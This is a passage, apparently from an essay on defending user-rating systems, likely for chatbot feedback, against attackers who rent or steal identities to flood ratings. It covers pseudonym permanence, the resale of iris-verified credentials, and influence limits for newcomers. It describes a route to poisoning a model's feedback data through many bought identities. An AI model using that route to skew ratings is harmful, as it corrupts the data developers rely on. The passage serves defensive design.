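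A permanent pseudonym also prevents an honest person with a wrongly low trust score from starting over with a new account. Old evidence would need to count for less over time, as in Jøsang and Ismail's system, and users would need a way to challenge their scores. Friedman and Resnick defend anonymity for people such as those who discuss AIDS in online support groups. Many people now ask chatbots equally private questions, and their conversations can identify them even if they use a pseudonym.

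Credentials also don't prove that the person using them is the person who received them. News outlets reported in 2023 that buyers in China were obtaining World IDs verified with the irises of people in countries such as Cambodia and Kenya. If a system accepts five ratings per person, an attacker who needs 250 has to rent or steal only 50 identities. Requiring a new scan before each batch of ratings would make stolen credentials less useful, but it would intrude further on honest users and wouldn't stop attackers from paying people to be scanned.

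Scarcer identities would still let a developer give newcomers more influence early on. If an attacker could obtain only 50 identities instead of a million, the influence limiter could start everyone at 0.02 instead of 0.000001 with the same limit on total damage. The honest newcomer in the example would then reach full influence after 19 items instead of 65.
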